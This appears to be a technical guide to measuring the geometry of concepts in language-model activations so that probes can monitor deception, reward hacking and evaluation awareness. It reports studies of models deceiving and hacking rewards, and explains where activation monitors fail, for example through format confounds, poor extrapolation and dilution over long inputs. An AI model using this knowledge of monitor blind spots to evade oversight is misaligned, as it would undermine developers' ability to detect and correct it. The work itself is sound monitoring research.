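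Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did well on every one. They conclude that the model has a general truth direction that narrower training fails to find. But a joint probe could also do well on every domain by adding up separate directions, as the example of seven perpendicular directions shows. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why the general direction was worse for steering. In Llama-8B, steering along most of the domain-specific directions increased the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along the general direction reduced it. The effects were small, and the test used only factual questions, which favours directions learned from facts.

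The transfer among the five types of truth is harder to explain if they share nothing. Ying and colleagues also removed the shared directions and found others that separated true from false statements in one domain but were near chance elsewhere. So the model appears to have both shared and domain-specific directions. Training can change the mixture. Probes trained on factual and other non-ethical truths detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter base model, but only 0.62 after chat training.

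Whether a model was instructed to deceive also matters. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B with spontaneous deception, where the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction. Measured over the response, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. A shared benign average cannot explain this overlap, because each setting had its own honest examples.

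Transfer between the two settings was uneven. Probes trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, but the best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.918 on spontaneous deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that learns them generalizes better.

A simpler explanation is that instructed deception may be so easy to detect that a poorly aligned probe still works. If the noise is the same in every direction, a cosine of 0.5 halves the separation for both probes. For classes that start nine standard deviations apart, this still leaves an AUROC of 0.999, but for classes that start three apart, the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.86. If instructed deception is that easy to detect, the uneven result is not evidence that the spontaneous probe captures a more general concept.

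Probes for finer distinctions transferred badly from instructed to spontaneous deception. Luikham trained probes on instructed examples to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart. The probes correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but 99.5% of honest responses, and they labelled much of the deception as honest. The model might represent spontaneous deception differently, or the threshold might just no longer fit the weaker signal.

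The direction for steering also came from a different token than the direction for detection. Directions taken from the last token of the prompt steered best, even though a probe at that token could barely detect whether the model was about to deceive spontaneously (AUROC 0.60).

Other researchers create deceptive models by fine-tuning, but this makes it harder to know what a probe detects. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong answers. For four of the models, a linear probe on an early layer told the two versions apart perfectly.

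A control experiment showed that fine-tuning leaves a strong pattern in the activations whatever the training data contain. Zolfaghari found that this pattern was largely separate from the honesty signal. But paraphrasing the questions reduced the probe's AUROC to near chance. The models also did not need to encode the right answers, so the probe may have detected a tendency to give wrong answers rather than an intention to deceive.

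These studies provide little evidence about curvature. Ying and colleagues and Luikham used only linear probes. Zolfaghari also trained a small neural network, but the linear probe was already perfect, so the network could not improve on it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares linear and nonlinear probes on different types of lie, but even a clear gain from a nonlinear probe could come from several separate directions instead of a curve.

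### Reward hacking

A model hacks its reward when it finds a way to score well without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Goodfire's *Monitoring and Discovering Reward Hacking with Internal Representations during LLM Evaluations* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, September 2026) is one of several recent attempts to detect this from the model's internal representations.

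*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks with deliberately wrong tests. An honest solution could not pass, so the model had to cheat or accept failure. Another model labelled the sentences in which Qwen decided to hack and those in which it declined. The team then computed two directions, one from other reasoning to hacking and one from other reasoning to declining.

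The hacking and declining directions had a cosine of 0.35, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. Hacking and declining both tend to happen when the model has finished thinking and is about to act, so the team suspects that both directions partly capture the end of a stretch of reasoning. If so, a monitor that uses the hacking direction alone could raise false alarms whenever the model is about to act.

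To remove the shared part, Meek and colleagues scaled both directions to length 1 and subtracted one from the other:

u = h − d, where h is the hacking direction and d is the declining direction

The result is perpendicular to h + d, the part they share, because (h − d)·(h + d) = 1 − 1 = 0. When the cosine between h and d is 0.35, u is about 55 degrees from the original hacking direction. So two reasonable ways of defining the negative examples produce very different "reward-hacking directions" from the same model. Two studies that seem to have found different concepts may only have used different comparisons, which is worth checking first.

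Limiting activity along the new direction reduced hacking from 27% of attempts to 3% or less at stronger settings, and the model still solved about as many normal tasks. It also reduced hacking in written tasks unrelated to code, although the team had to choose new steering settings because the activations were distributed differently. Steering the model towards hacking while it wrote short stories made the characters lie more often, which suggests that the direction has some overlap with deception.

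But Meek and colleagues tested only one model, and they computed the directions from just 24 transcripts, five of which contained no hacking sentences. They also didn't test whether adding further directions would capture more of the signal. Successful steering along one direction doesn't rule this out, as refusal shows.

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) used many more dimensions. It passed activations through sparse autoencoders, reduced the resulting features to principal components, and trained a linear classifier on those. The training examples came from two fine-tuned versions of each model, one trained on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking.

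On versions trained on a mixture of the two, the monitor had F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.95, measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks caught.) The monitor's average score also tended to rise with the share of hacking examples in the training data. But a detector of fine-tuning fingerprints, which Zolfaghari's control shows is a real concern, could show the same trend, because mixtures with more hacking examples would resemble the hacking version more closely.

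*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) extracted separate directions for taking shortcuts, deception and evaluation awareness, using pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. Each direction classified all 20 held-out pairs correctly, but with so few pairs, a direction that is right 86% of the time still has a 5% chance of a perfect score. The result also doesn't show that the three directions are distinct, since a probe for one concept might have done well on the others.

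### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A monitor for it would help developers judge whether good behaviour in a test is likely to continue in normal use.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) derived a direction from just 16 pairs of prompts, which told the model that it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator, and used it to distinguish real conversations from honesty benchmark questions. In each of six models, at least one layer gave an AUROC above 0.7. In some other layers the AUROC was below 0.5, so the direction ranked the prompts backwards, much as a truth probe trained on affirmative statements does with negated ones.

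The direction seems stable once a model has had its first round of instruction training. In the two Olmo models, the directions from later training stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other, but only 0.72 and 0.83 with the directions from the base models. Even with a stable direction, a probe could be relying on the difference between how benchmark questions and real conversations are written.

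*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much format can matter. The team asked 37 models to judge whether a conversation was a test. Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 0.676 on ordinary transcripts, but this fell to 0.508, near chance, when the team varied the format and purpose of the prompts separately. The model had largely treated anything that looked like a benchmark as a test. The paper also cites Devbunova (2026), who found that standard probes mainly track prompt format, but that training them on examples with format and purpose varied separately recovers a real signal.

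Different measures of evaluation awareness also agree poorly. Heidari and colleagues found almost no relation between a prompt's probe score and whether the model mentioned being tested, with correlations below 0.19. Such mentions were rare, which makes a relation harder to detect, but steering along the probe's direction made them more common. Nayan and colleagues compared measures of detection, behaviour and control across models and found only one significant correlation out of 15.

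This does not prove that the models represent several kinds of evaluation awareness, because a single internal signal could affect a model's words in one situation and its actions in another. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to compare the directions for several kinds of test in the same model while holding the format constant.

### Which possibility the evidence favours

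| Concept | Best-supported possibility | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A flat subspace in which most categories share a component | Whether the directions found by optimisation matter in normal use |
| Truth of simple statements | A flat subspace with a general axis and one that depends on negation | How many more axes other kinds of statement need |
| Deception | Several related concepts that share some directions | Whether the shared part reflects intent to deceive |
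| Reward hacking | Undecided: one direction works, but others may too | Small samples and the choice of comparison |
| Evaluation awareness | Undecided: one direction carries some signal | How much of the signal is prompt format |

No study has shown that an oversight concept lies on a continuous curve. There is equally little evidence against a curve, because almost all studies of these concepts sort examples into two groups, such as honest and deceptive. The averages of two groups always lie on a straight line, whatever the shape between them. Detecting a bend requires at least three ordered levels of the same concept, with the topic and format held constant.

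That is most practical for concepts that vary by degree, such as the stakes of a conversation or how confident a model is that it is being tested.

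## Measuring the shape of a concept before trusting a probe

A developer can measure the shape of a graded concept in six steps.

| Step | Main choice | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect examples | Which levels and contexts to include | Letting the topic, length or wording change with the level |
| 2. Count dimensions | Which estimators to use | Measuring the dimension of the text as a whole instead of the concept |
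| 3. Estimate curvature | How large a neighbourhood to use | Mistaking noise for a bend |
| 4. Compare shapes | Which candidates to test | Taking the best fit as proof that no other shape fits |
| 5. Hold out conditions | Which topics and levels to leave out | Testing only new examples of familiar conditions |
| 6. Run controls | What to shuffle | Shuffling near-copies of an example separately |

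### Collecting graded examples

Every level should appear in every topic, with the same number of examples and similar lengths and formats. If most of the highest-stakes conversations are medical, the direction from level 4 to level 5 will partly reflect the medical topic. Three levels are enough to reveal a bend, but with only three, a smooth arc looks the same as one odd level in the middle, so five or more are better. A quantity such as the amount of money at risk can supply hundreds of closely spaced values, which some of the methods below need.

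The developer then subtracts each topic's average activation, because context can shift all the levels together, as it does with weekdays. The activations should come from the layer and token that the monitor will read, since the shape can differ at other layers and tokens.

### Linear and intrinsic dimension

If a representation spans more linear dimensions than the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it, it must be curved. The lecture notes *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) use the gap between these two numbers as a rough measure of nonlinearity.

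Parallel analysis estimates the number of straight axes:

1. Find the principal axes and the variance along each.
2. Shuffle each entry of the activations separately across the examples. This breaks the correlations between entries but keeps each entry's own spread.
3. Find the axes of the shuffled data, and repeat about 200 times.
4. Keep the axes whose variance exceeds the shuffled value at least 95% of the time.

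The shuffling matters because some axes look important by chance. In 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 entries of pure noise, the leading axis has about nine times the variance of a single entry.

The participation ratio is a quicker alternative. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the axes, it equals

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

The participation ratio is 1 if one axis has all the variance and N if N axes share it equally. It is 3.3 for the bell-shaped code with σ = 0.1 described earlier, even though that code represents only one variable.

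We can estimate intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. If we double the radius around a point, the number of neighbours inside doubles on a line, quadruples on a surface and grows by a factor of 2ᵈ in d dimensions. The two-nearest-neighbour method (Two-NN) uses only the ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's. The probability that this ratio exceeds m is m⁻ᵈ, so its median is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface, 1.12 in six dimensions and 1.035 in twenty. The medians get closer together as d grows, so high dimensions are hard to tell apart.

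The Levina–Bickel maximum-likelihood method uses k neighbours of each point. If rⱼ is the distance to the j-th neighbour, then log(rₖ/rⱼ) averages 1/d over the nearer neighbours, so

d ≈ 1 / average of log(rₖ/rⱼ)

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this formula, with k = 20, to the activations of a model solving maths problems.

### How the estimates go wrong

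*Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, by Altan, Solla and colleagues, tested these methods on simulated recordings whose true dimension was known. Each kind of error has a different effect:

- **Curvature.** On strongly curved six-dimensional data, the linear methods overestimated the dimension, in the worst case by more than 400%.
- **Noise.** When noise had only 1% of the signal's power, both nearest-neighbour methods overestimated the dimension of curved data by about 200%.
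- **High dimension.** On curved data without noise, the nearest-neighbour estimates became too low once the true dimension passed six, and stopped rising once it passed about 13. No method was reliable above 20.
- **Sample size.** For curved six-dimensional data, the maximum-likelihood method needed about 600 examples, and Two-NN more than twice as many.

These errors can also cancel out. Fadanni and colleagues trained a small network to respond in the direction of a stimulus. Its activity should have two intrinsic dimensions, one for the angle and one for the time since the trial began.

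| Method | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis | 7 |
| Two-NN | 7.03 |
| Two-NN after thinning out the points | 2.05 |
| Maximum likelihood | 3.34 |
| Fadanni and colleagues' local method | 2.35 |

The first two rows agree by accident, so a developer who compared only those would wrongly conclude that the manifold is flat. Parallel analysis counted the extra axes that the curve bends into, while Two-NN mostly measured noise. Thinning out the points helps because the distances between the remaining neighbours are larger than the noise. An estimate that changes a lot after thinning isn't safe to use.

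A more basic problem with language models is that a nearest-neighbour estimate on ordinary text reflects everything that varies in the text, so an estimate of 15 doesn't measure the dimension of stakes in particular. If the developer varies only the stakes and averages over wordings, the intrinsic dimension should be one. A higher value may mean that "stakes" combines two variables, such as how bad the harm is and how likely it is.

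### Local curvature

To measure curvature directly, the developer takes a point's neighbours, fits a flat tangent plane to them with principal component analysis, and measures how far they lie from the plane. At a distance u from the point of contact, a curve of radius R is about u²/(2R) from its tangent. *Robust Graph Condensation via Classification Complexity Mitigation* (2025), a paper on graph learning, gives the general version of this method, which fits a quadratic surface over the tangent plane.

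The result depends on the size of the neighbourhood. On a circle, neighbours within 10 degrees on either side have 0.2% of their variance off the tangent line, while neighbours within 40 degrees have 3.2%. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tangent-plane residuals of around 10⁻⁵ in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. This shows that the activations are nearly flat over short distances, as any smooth curve is, but a concept could still bend a long way between its extremes.

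Measuring neighbourhoods of several sizes also helps to separate curvature from noise. Distance from the plane grows with the square of the neighbourhood's width if it comes from curvature, but stays constant if it comes from noise. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, combined measurements at several sizes for every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and also measured how fast the tangent plane turns between nearby points. The two measures had a correlation of 0.98. Curvature rose through the early layers and then stayed high, while intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers. These figures come from each layer's activity on general web text, so we can't use them to tell whether a particular concept curves.

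Another test uses the fact that the average of a neighbourhood of points on a curve lies off the curve, on its inner side. According to *Identifying Neural State Changes due to Gain versus Off-Manifold Displacement*, the gap between the average and the curve is approximately half the neighbourhood's mean squared width times its mean curvature. Fadanni and colleagues divide the distance from the average to the closest point by the typical distance between nearest neighbours. This ratio almost never exceeded 2 in their tests on flat data, so they discard neighbourhoods with a higher ratio. On a rolled-up sheet, the ratio was 0.9 for a neighbourhood of 500 points and about 15 for one of 4,000.

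A low ratio is weak evidence of flatness if the data are noisy. When noise is spread across many dimensions, the distance from the average to any point is about 0.7 times the distance between two points, so the ratio stays near 0.7 even if the underlying curve bends.

When a concept has too few levels to form neighbourhoods, the developer can measure the angle between one step (say, from the average for level 1 to the average for level 2) and the next. Noise biases this angle because an error in the average for level 2 shifts the two steps in opposite directions, so pure noise typically gives a turn of 120 degrees. To remove the bias, the developer can split the examples in half, compute the steps in each half, and take dot products only between steps from different halves. Angles between averages are safer than angles between trained probes, which can depend on the optimizer.

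*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reduces activations to 64 principal components, averages them for each value of the concept, and fits a smooth curve through the averages. As with weekdays, points on the curve between the averages may not correspond to anything the model represents.

### Comparing candidate shapes

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turn the choice of shape into a contest. Each candidate specifies how far apart any two examples should be, given their labels. If Δ is the difference between two labels on a scale from 0 to 1, some of the candidates are:

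| Shape | Ideal distance |
|---|---|
| Line | Δ |
| Half circle | 2·sin(πΔ/2) |
| Circle | 2·sin(π·min(Δ, 1 − Δ)) |
| Separate clusters | 0 for equal labels, otherwise 1 |

A logarithmic line uses the difference between the logarithms of the labels instead. For each candidate, the method finds the matrix W that projects activations into three dimensions and minimises

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)²

where dᵢⱼ is the ideal distance between examples i and j. It then scores the projection on held-out examples by its stress,

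S = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

A stress of 0 is a perfect fit.

Tiblias and colleagues gave language models short stories about three people and asked questions about time. When the models were asked who acted first, a circle best fitted their representations of the dates in nearly every case. When they were asked who was born in a particular season, the representations of the same dates formed separate clusters at the end of the prompt. A model can therefore turn a continuous representation into categories when the question requires them, so the shape needs to be measured at the token the monitor reads, on prompts similar to those it will monitor.

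Durations and frequencies fitted a logarithmic line, with the step from days to weeks about as long as the step from months to years. But the durations in the data were spaced logarithmically, so the team could not rule out that the fit was an artefact of that spacing.

Two checks support the method. Shuffling the labels raised the stress for a line fitted to durations and start dates from 0.07–0.11 to about 0.6. Adding noise to the subspace found for a date made Llama-3.2-3B answer less accurately, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

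The scores for different shapes were often so close that repeated cross-validation could not separate them, and the team needed 500 rounds of resampling to pick the best shape. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that models may hold several valid shapes at once. Another likely reason is that the projection W can drop axes. If a code has one axis for z and another for z², dropping the second leaves a perfect line, so a line can score best even though the code curves. The method finds shapes that a code contains, which is useful for a linear readout but doesn't show whether the code itself is straight.

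This problem is worse when there are few levels. Five averages that span four axes can be projected exactly onto any arrangement of five points, so every candidate fits. The developer needs to either use more levels or fit W on some and test it on the others.

### Finding shapes with sparse autoencoders

The methods so far need labels. A sparse autoencoder doesn't, but it tends to break a curve into pieces. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which its features can represent a manifold:

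- **Capture.** A small set of features is active for every point on the manifold and works as a set of axes.
- **Shattering.** Each feature covers its own stretch of the manifold, like a tile.
- **Dilution.** Many features partly overlap, and no small set of them covers the whole manifold.

The team trained five kinds of autoencoder on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found dilution, meaning that reconstructing a manifold took far more features than the manifold had axes. Individual features had smooth bumps of activity, like neurons in a population code. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the decade and others to the last digit. In the line-breaking model, Gurnee and colleagues found that two features were active at a time for most character counts.

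A monitor built on a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature could miss much of a concept's range. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* shows one feature for cold weather and another for extreme heat at opposite ends of a single temperature curve. A "high stakes" feature might similarly respond to serious financial decisions but not to threats to someone's life.

To recover the whole shape, Bhalla and colleagues group features by when they are active. They set sᵢ to +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not, and fit

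p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between features i and j. Two features that tile the same curve are rarely active together, so their link is strongly negative. Features that jointly span a curve have positive links. Strong links of either sign therefore suggest that features belong to the same curve.

In a test on colours, days and temperature, these links separated the three groups clearly, but similarity between the features' directions did not. Engels and colleagues grouped features by direction, so their search may have missed many shapes. The new method recovered curves for temperature, colour and political bias, and found another for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. However, the test used only three features per concept, and Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of recovery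 unreliable because many features respond to several things.

Curvature also limits how much of an activation the autoencoder reproduces. In an experiment on 150 synthetic manifolds, Zaher and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell as they added features, while curvature better predicted the error that remained with the largest dictionary. Flat manifolds left almost no error. A developer who measures a concept's shape from reconstructed activations may therefore miss some of its curvature, and should use the original activations instead.

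### Held-out conditions and controls

A probe for a graded concept needs two tests of cross-condition generalization. The first leaves whole topics out of the training data to check whether the probe's direction carries over to new contexts. The second leaves out some levels of the concept to check whether the probe can extrapolate to them, which the decoder for juice value in monkeys failed to do.

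Shuffled labels show what score the procedure gives when there is nothing to find. The developer should shuffle levels within each topic, and give all paraphrases of one conversation the same shuffled level. Otherwise, recognising a paraphrase from the training data would help the probe with the real labels but not with the shuffled ones. The control task described earlier, with random labels for words, is a further check. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) notes that linear probes can reach high accuracy on such tasks.

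Chun and colleagues therefore used manifold capacity alongside probes to follow a model through its written reasoning. They gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning 256 logic problems, each a tree of 31 true-or-false steps. The model answered 99% correctly with written reasoning and 59% without it. For each step, the team grouped the activations by whether the answer was "true" or "false", then estimated N\*, the smallest number of random dimensions in which a flat boundary separates the two groups. The capacity is 2/N\*.

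To calculate N\*, they reverse the sign of the "false" activations and form the cone of all non-negative mixtures of these and the "true" activations. N\* is the average squared length of a random Gaussian vector's projection onto this cone. If all the "true" activations were identical, and all the "false" ones were identical and perpendicular to them, N\* would be 1 and the capacity 2. If all 256 activations were perpendicular to each other, N\* would be 128 and the capacity 0.016. A probe could fit its training labels perfectly in both cases.

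The capacity for a step peaked just before the model wrote the answer to that step, then fell quickly. It rose again, to a lower peak, when a later step used the answer. This second peak remained when the prompt stopped the model from writing the earlier answers, so it was not just preparation for repeating them. The same pattern appeared in a task written in ordinary prose about applicants' eligibility.

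Probe accuracy alone would not have shown most of this. It stayed above 90% during the next two steps, while capacity fell almost to its random baseline. A probe can therefore detect a conclusion that the model reached earlier and may no longer be using. The direction that separated "true" from "false" also changed between when the model solved a step and when it recalled the answer, so a probe trained at one point in the reasoning may fail at another.

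Chun and colleagues suggest that the model clears space for its next computation. The capacity results alone do not establish this, because capacity concerns random subspaces, and later layers can read one particular direction. Both tasks had a fixed tree structure, and the team has not tested open-ended reasoning or models with 70 billion parameters or more.

### A worked example: five levels of stakes

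Suppose a developer wants to monitor the stakes of conversations on a scale from 1 (choosing a film) to 5 (a threat to someone's life). The numbers in this example are invented but follow from one consistent geometry. For each level, the developer collects 30 conversations in each of eight topics, 240 in total, and then subtracts the topic averages. Noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each of 400 directions.

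**Dimensions.** The five level averages have variances of 3.9, 0.72, 0.33 and 0.33 along their four axes. When the developer shuffles the levels, the largest variance is below 0.42 in 95% of cases. The first two axes exceed this threshold, so they are real. Subtracting the noise variance of 0.33 from each axis leaves the first with 90% of the remaining variance. A 90% cut-off would therefore have dropped the second axis and missed the bend.

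**Curvature.** The raw angle between successive steps is about 86 degrees, which looks dramatic, but a perfectly straight code with this much noise would give 83. With the split-half correction, the angle is 30 degrees at every level. The averages lie at these positions:

| Level | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.6 | −0.7 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.6 | −0.7 |

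The path through the five levels is 6.2 units long, 20% longer than the straight line between its ends.

**Shape.** Supervised multi-dimensional scaling can't decide between a line and a half circle. On these averages, both have a stress of about 0.004.

A probe that separates levels 4 and 5 from levels 1 and 2 has an AUROC of 0.99 on familiar topics and 0.97 on held-out ones. On the harder task of telling level 5 from level 4, the same probe scores 0.78, while the best direction for that task would score 0.86. A probe trained to tell level 1 from level 2 does no better than chance on this task, because the step from level 1 to level 2 is perpendicular to the step from level 4 to level 5.

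**Controls.** With shuffled levels, the AUROC stays near 0.5. The true order of the levels gives the shortest path through their averages. There are 60 possible orders, counting each order and its reverse as one, so this would happen by chance 1.7% of the time.

Stakes follow an arc in two dimensions. The developer can trust one linear probe to separate high from low stakes in topics like those tested, but should not treat its score as a measure of severity, because the step from level 4 to level 5 raises the score 27% less than the step from level 3 to level 4.

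The largest risk comes from conversations more extreme than any in the data. If the arc continued in the same way, a conversation at level 7 would get the same score as one at level 5, and one at level 8 the same score as one at level 4. The developer can't tell from the five levels whether this happens, and so needs examples more extreme than any the monitor is likely to be given.

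## Choosing between one linear probe, several, and a nonlinear one

When one direction doesn't capture a concept, a developer can train several linear probes or a single probe with a curved boundary. Researchers who build brain–computer interfaces face a similar choice when they try to read intended muscle activity from the motor cortex of people with paralysis. A linear decoder that works for one movement often fails for another.

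### A precedent from motor cortex

In *Unsupervised, piecewise linear decoding enables an accurate prediction of muscle activity*, Ma, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2025) recorded from the motor cortex and 16 arm and hand muscles of two monkeys. The monkeys performed three grasping tasks in a laboratory chair and three in a cage where they could move freely. A linear decoder trained on one task predicted muscle activity well on that task but badly on the others. A single linear decoder trained on all six tasks was a poor compromise.

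The team's alternative switches between linear decoders:

1. Reduce the neural activity to 12 principal components, which contained over 70% of the variance.
2. Group the points with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a chosen number of overlapping clouds. This step uses no task labels.
3. For each cluster, fit a linear decoder that predicts muscle activity from the last 200 milliseconds of neural activity. The fit uses ridge regression, which penalises large weights.
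4. In use, find the cluster that the current activity belongs to and apply that cluster's decoder. Repeat every 25 milliseconds.

The table shows the share of the variation in muscle activity that each decoder predicted.

| Decoder | Monkey T | Monkey P |
|---|---|---|
| One linear decoder | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Two clusters | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Ten clusters (T) or twelve (P) | 0.69 | 0.64 |

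The piecewise decoder performed only slightly better than the recurrent network, and a larger network might have matched it. But the decoder took 3.3 seconds to train on 15 minutes of data, while the network took 175 seconds.

The clusters did not need clear boundaries. They scored only about 0.2 on a scale where 0 means overlapping clusters and 1 means well-separated ones. Local linear fits can still help when clusters overlap this much, because a series of short straight pieces can follow a smooth curve.

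The piecewise decoder works poorly on behaviour outside its training data. When Ma and colleagues left one task out of training, it failed on that task, as did the single linear decoder and the recurrent network. All three were also much less accurate on spontaneous behaviour such as grooming and scratching. Combining the decoders of nearby clusters did not help with points far from any cluster. A switching decoder always assigns activity to some cluster, even when that activity is unlike its training data, so a monitor of this kind needs a separate alarm for activations far from every cluster.

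### The options for a language model

The table lists the main ways to score a single activation x and the number of weights each needs when activations have 4,096 entries.

| Readout | Score | Weights to learn |
|---|---|---|
| One linear probe | w·x + b | 4,097 |
| Set of linear probes | The largest of wₖ·x + bₖ | 65,552 for 16 probes |
| Piecewise linear probe | w_c·x + b_c, where c is the cluster of x | 40,970 for ten clusters, plus the clustering |
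| Quadratic probe | w·x + xᵀWx + b | About 8.4 million, or 45,000 if W has rank 10 |
| Small neural network | a·ReLU(Ax) | About 410,000 for 100 hidden units |

**A set of probes** raises an alarm if any probe in it does. This works well when subtypes of a concept have different directions and strong signals. In the earlier example of seven kinds of lie with perpendicular directions, each kind was eight standard deviations from honest answers. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a single probe that adds the seven directions together catches 76% of the lies. Seven separate probes with the same total false-alarm rate catch nearly all of them.

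When the signal is weaker, adding probes can make detection worse. If lies are only three standard deviations from honest answers, the right probe alone catches 75% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the developer adds 15 probes with independent errors, every threshold has to rise to keep the total false-alarm rate at 1%, and the right probe then catches only 41% of lies. With four probes in total, it would catch 58%.

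**A piecewise linear probe** applies only one of its linear probes to each input, so it avoids this penalty but depends on choosing the right one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the truth direction is g + p for affirmative statements and g − p for negated ones. If noise is equal in every direction, switching between these two directions separates true from false statements 1.85 times as widely as using g alone. But applying the affirmative probe to negated statements would rank false ones above true ones, a mistake that g avoids.

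**A quadratic probe** adds a weight for every product of two entries. It can therefore read a mismatch between what a model says and what it believes, even where a flat boundary cannot. It is also the best possible readout if both classes are normally distributed but spread out differently. The log of the odds is then

½(x − μ⁻)ᵀC₋⁻¹(x − μ⁻) − ½(x − μ⁺)ᵀC₊⁻¹(x − μ⁺) + constant

where the matrices C₊ and C₋ describe the spread of each class. If the spreads are equal, the squared terms cancel and leave a weighted sum, so a linear probe is already optimal.

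In 2025, James Oldfield and colleagues introduced truncated polynomial classifiers, which extend linear probes with products of two or more entries of the activation vector. A monitor can compute the linear part first and add the product terms, which take more computation, only for uncertain cases.

**A small neural network** with ReLU units is also piecewise linear. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each hidden unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, and the score is linear as long as the same units are nonzero. Unlike the motor cortex decoder, the network learns from the labels where to switch between linear rules. This makes it more flexible, but it is harder to see which rule it applies to a given input.

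### Reading a position along a curve

For a graded concept such as stakes, a developer may want the level itself. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, introduced linear field probing, which replaces a single weight vector with a family of them. Each value z of the concept has its own vector Ψ(z), and the score for that value is

f(x, z) = x·Ψ(z)

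The monitor reports the value with the highest score. Each score is a weighted sum, but picking the highest one makes the readout nonlinear.

On the head-direction circle, the vector for heading z is (cos z, sin z). When the animal faces θ, that vector's score is cos(θ − z), which is highest when z equals θ. The scores from the whole family of probes can therefore distinguish headings that get the same score from a single probe. Yocum and colleagues also prove that the shape traced by the vectors determines which functions of z can be represented linearly. For the circle, these are the weighted sums of cos z and sin z.

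In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested such a family on Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and it learned from these lists to predict numbers with the same average and spread. As the average rose from 300 to 700, the model's activations moved along a curve.

The team trained a classifier with one weight vector for each of nine averages. It was 87% accurate in the first layer and 99% accurate in the last. The vectors changed smoothly from one average to the next, so the team could estimate the vector for 350 from the vectors for 300 and 400 without further training. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 got steadily worse on pairs further along the curve.

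In the earlier example with five levels of stakes, a family of probes could use the best direction for each pair of neighbouring levels. It would distinguish level 5 from level 4 better than the single probe trained on high against low stakes. The method requires labels for every level, or at least for levels close enough together to interpolate, and gives no reliable reading beyond the highest level in the training data. Sarfati and colleagues tested it only on number distributions, where they knew the correct value exactly.

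### Combining scores across tokens

A probe's behaviour on long inputs depends heavily on how it pools its token scores. Kramár and colleagues compared several methods for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their more complex probes first pass each token's activation through a small neural network. If the result for token j is yⱼ, the main options are:

- **Mean.** Average v·yⱼ over all tokens.
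- **Attention.** Take a weighted average of v·yⱼ, where the weight of each token is proportional to exp(q·yⱼ). The probe learns both v and q.
- **MultiMax.** Take the highest v·yⱼ.
- **Rolling attention.** Compute the attention average in every window of ten consecutive tokens, and take the highest.

The last three methods usually have several "heads", each with its own v, and add up their results.

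Attention can pick out a short harmful passage, but only if the rest of the input isn't too long. Suppose ten harmful tokens have q·y = 7 and all the others have q·y = 0. Each harmful token gets about 1,100 (e⁷) times the weight of an ordinary one. Together, the ten harmful tokens get 92% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 1% in a prompt of a million.

MultiMax has the opposite problem, because each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one in a million harmless tokens scores above the threshold, and token scores are independent, a harmless 1,000-token prompt sets off the alarm 0.1% of the time and a harmless 900,000-token prompt does so 59% of the time.

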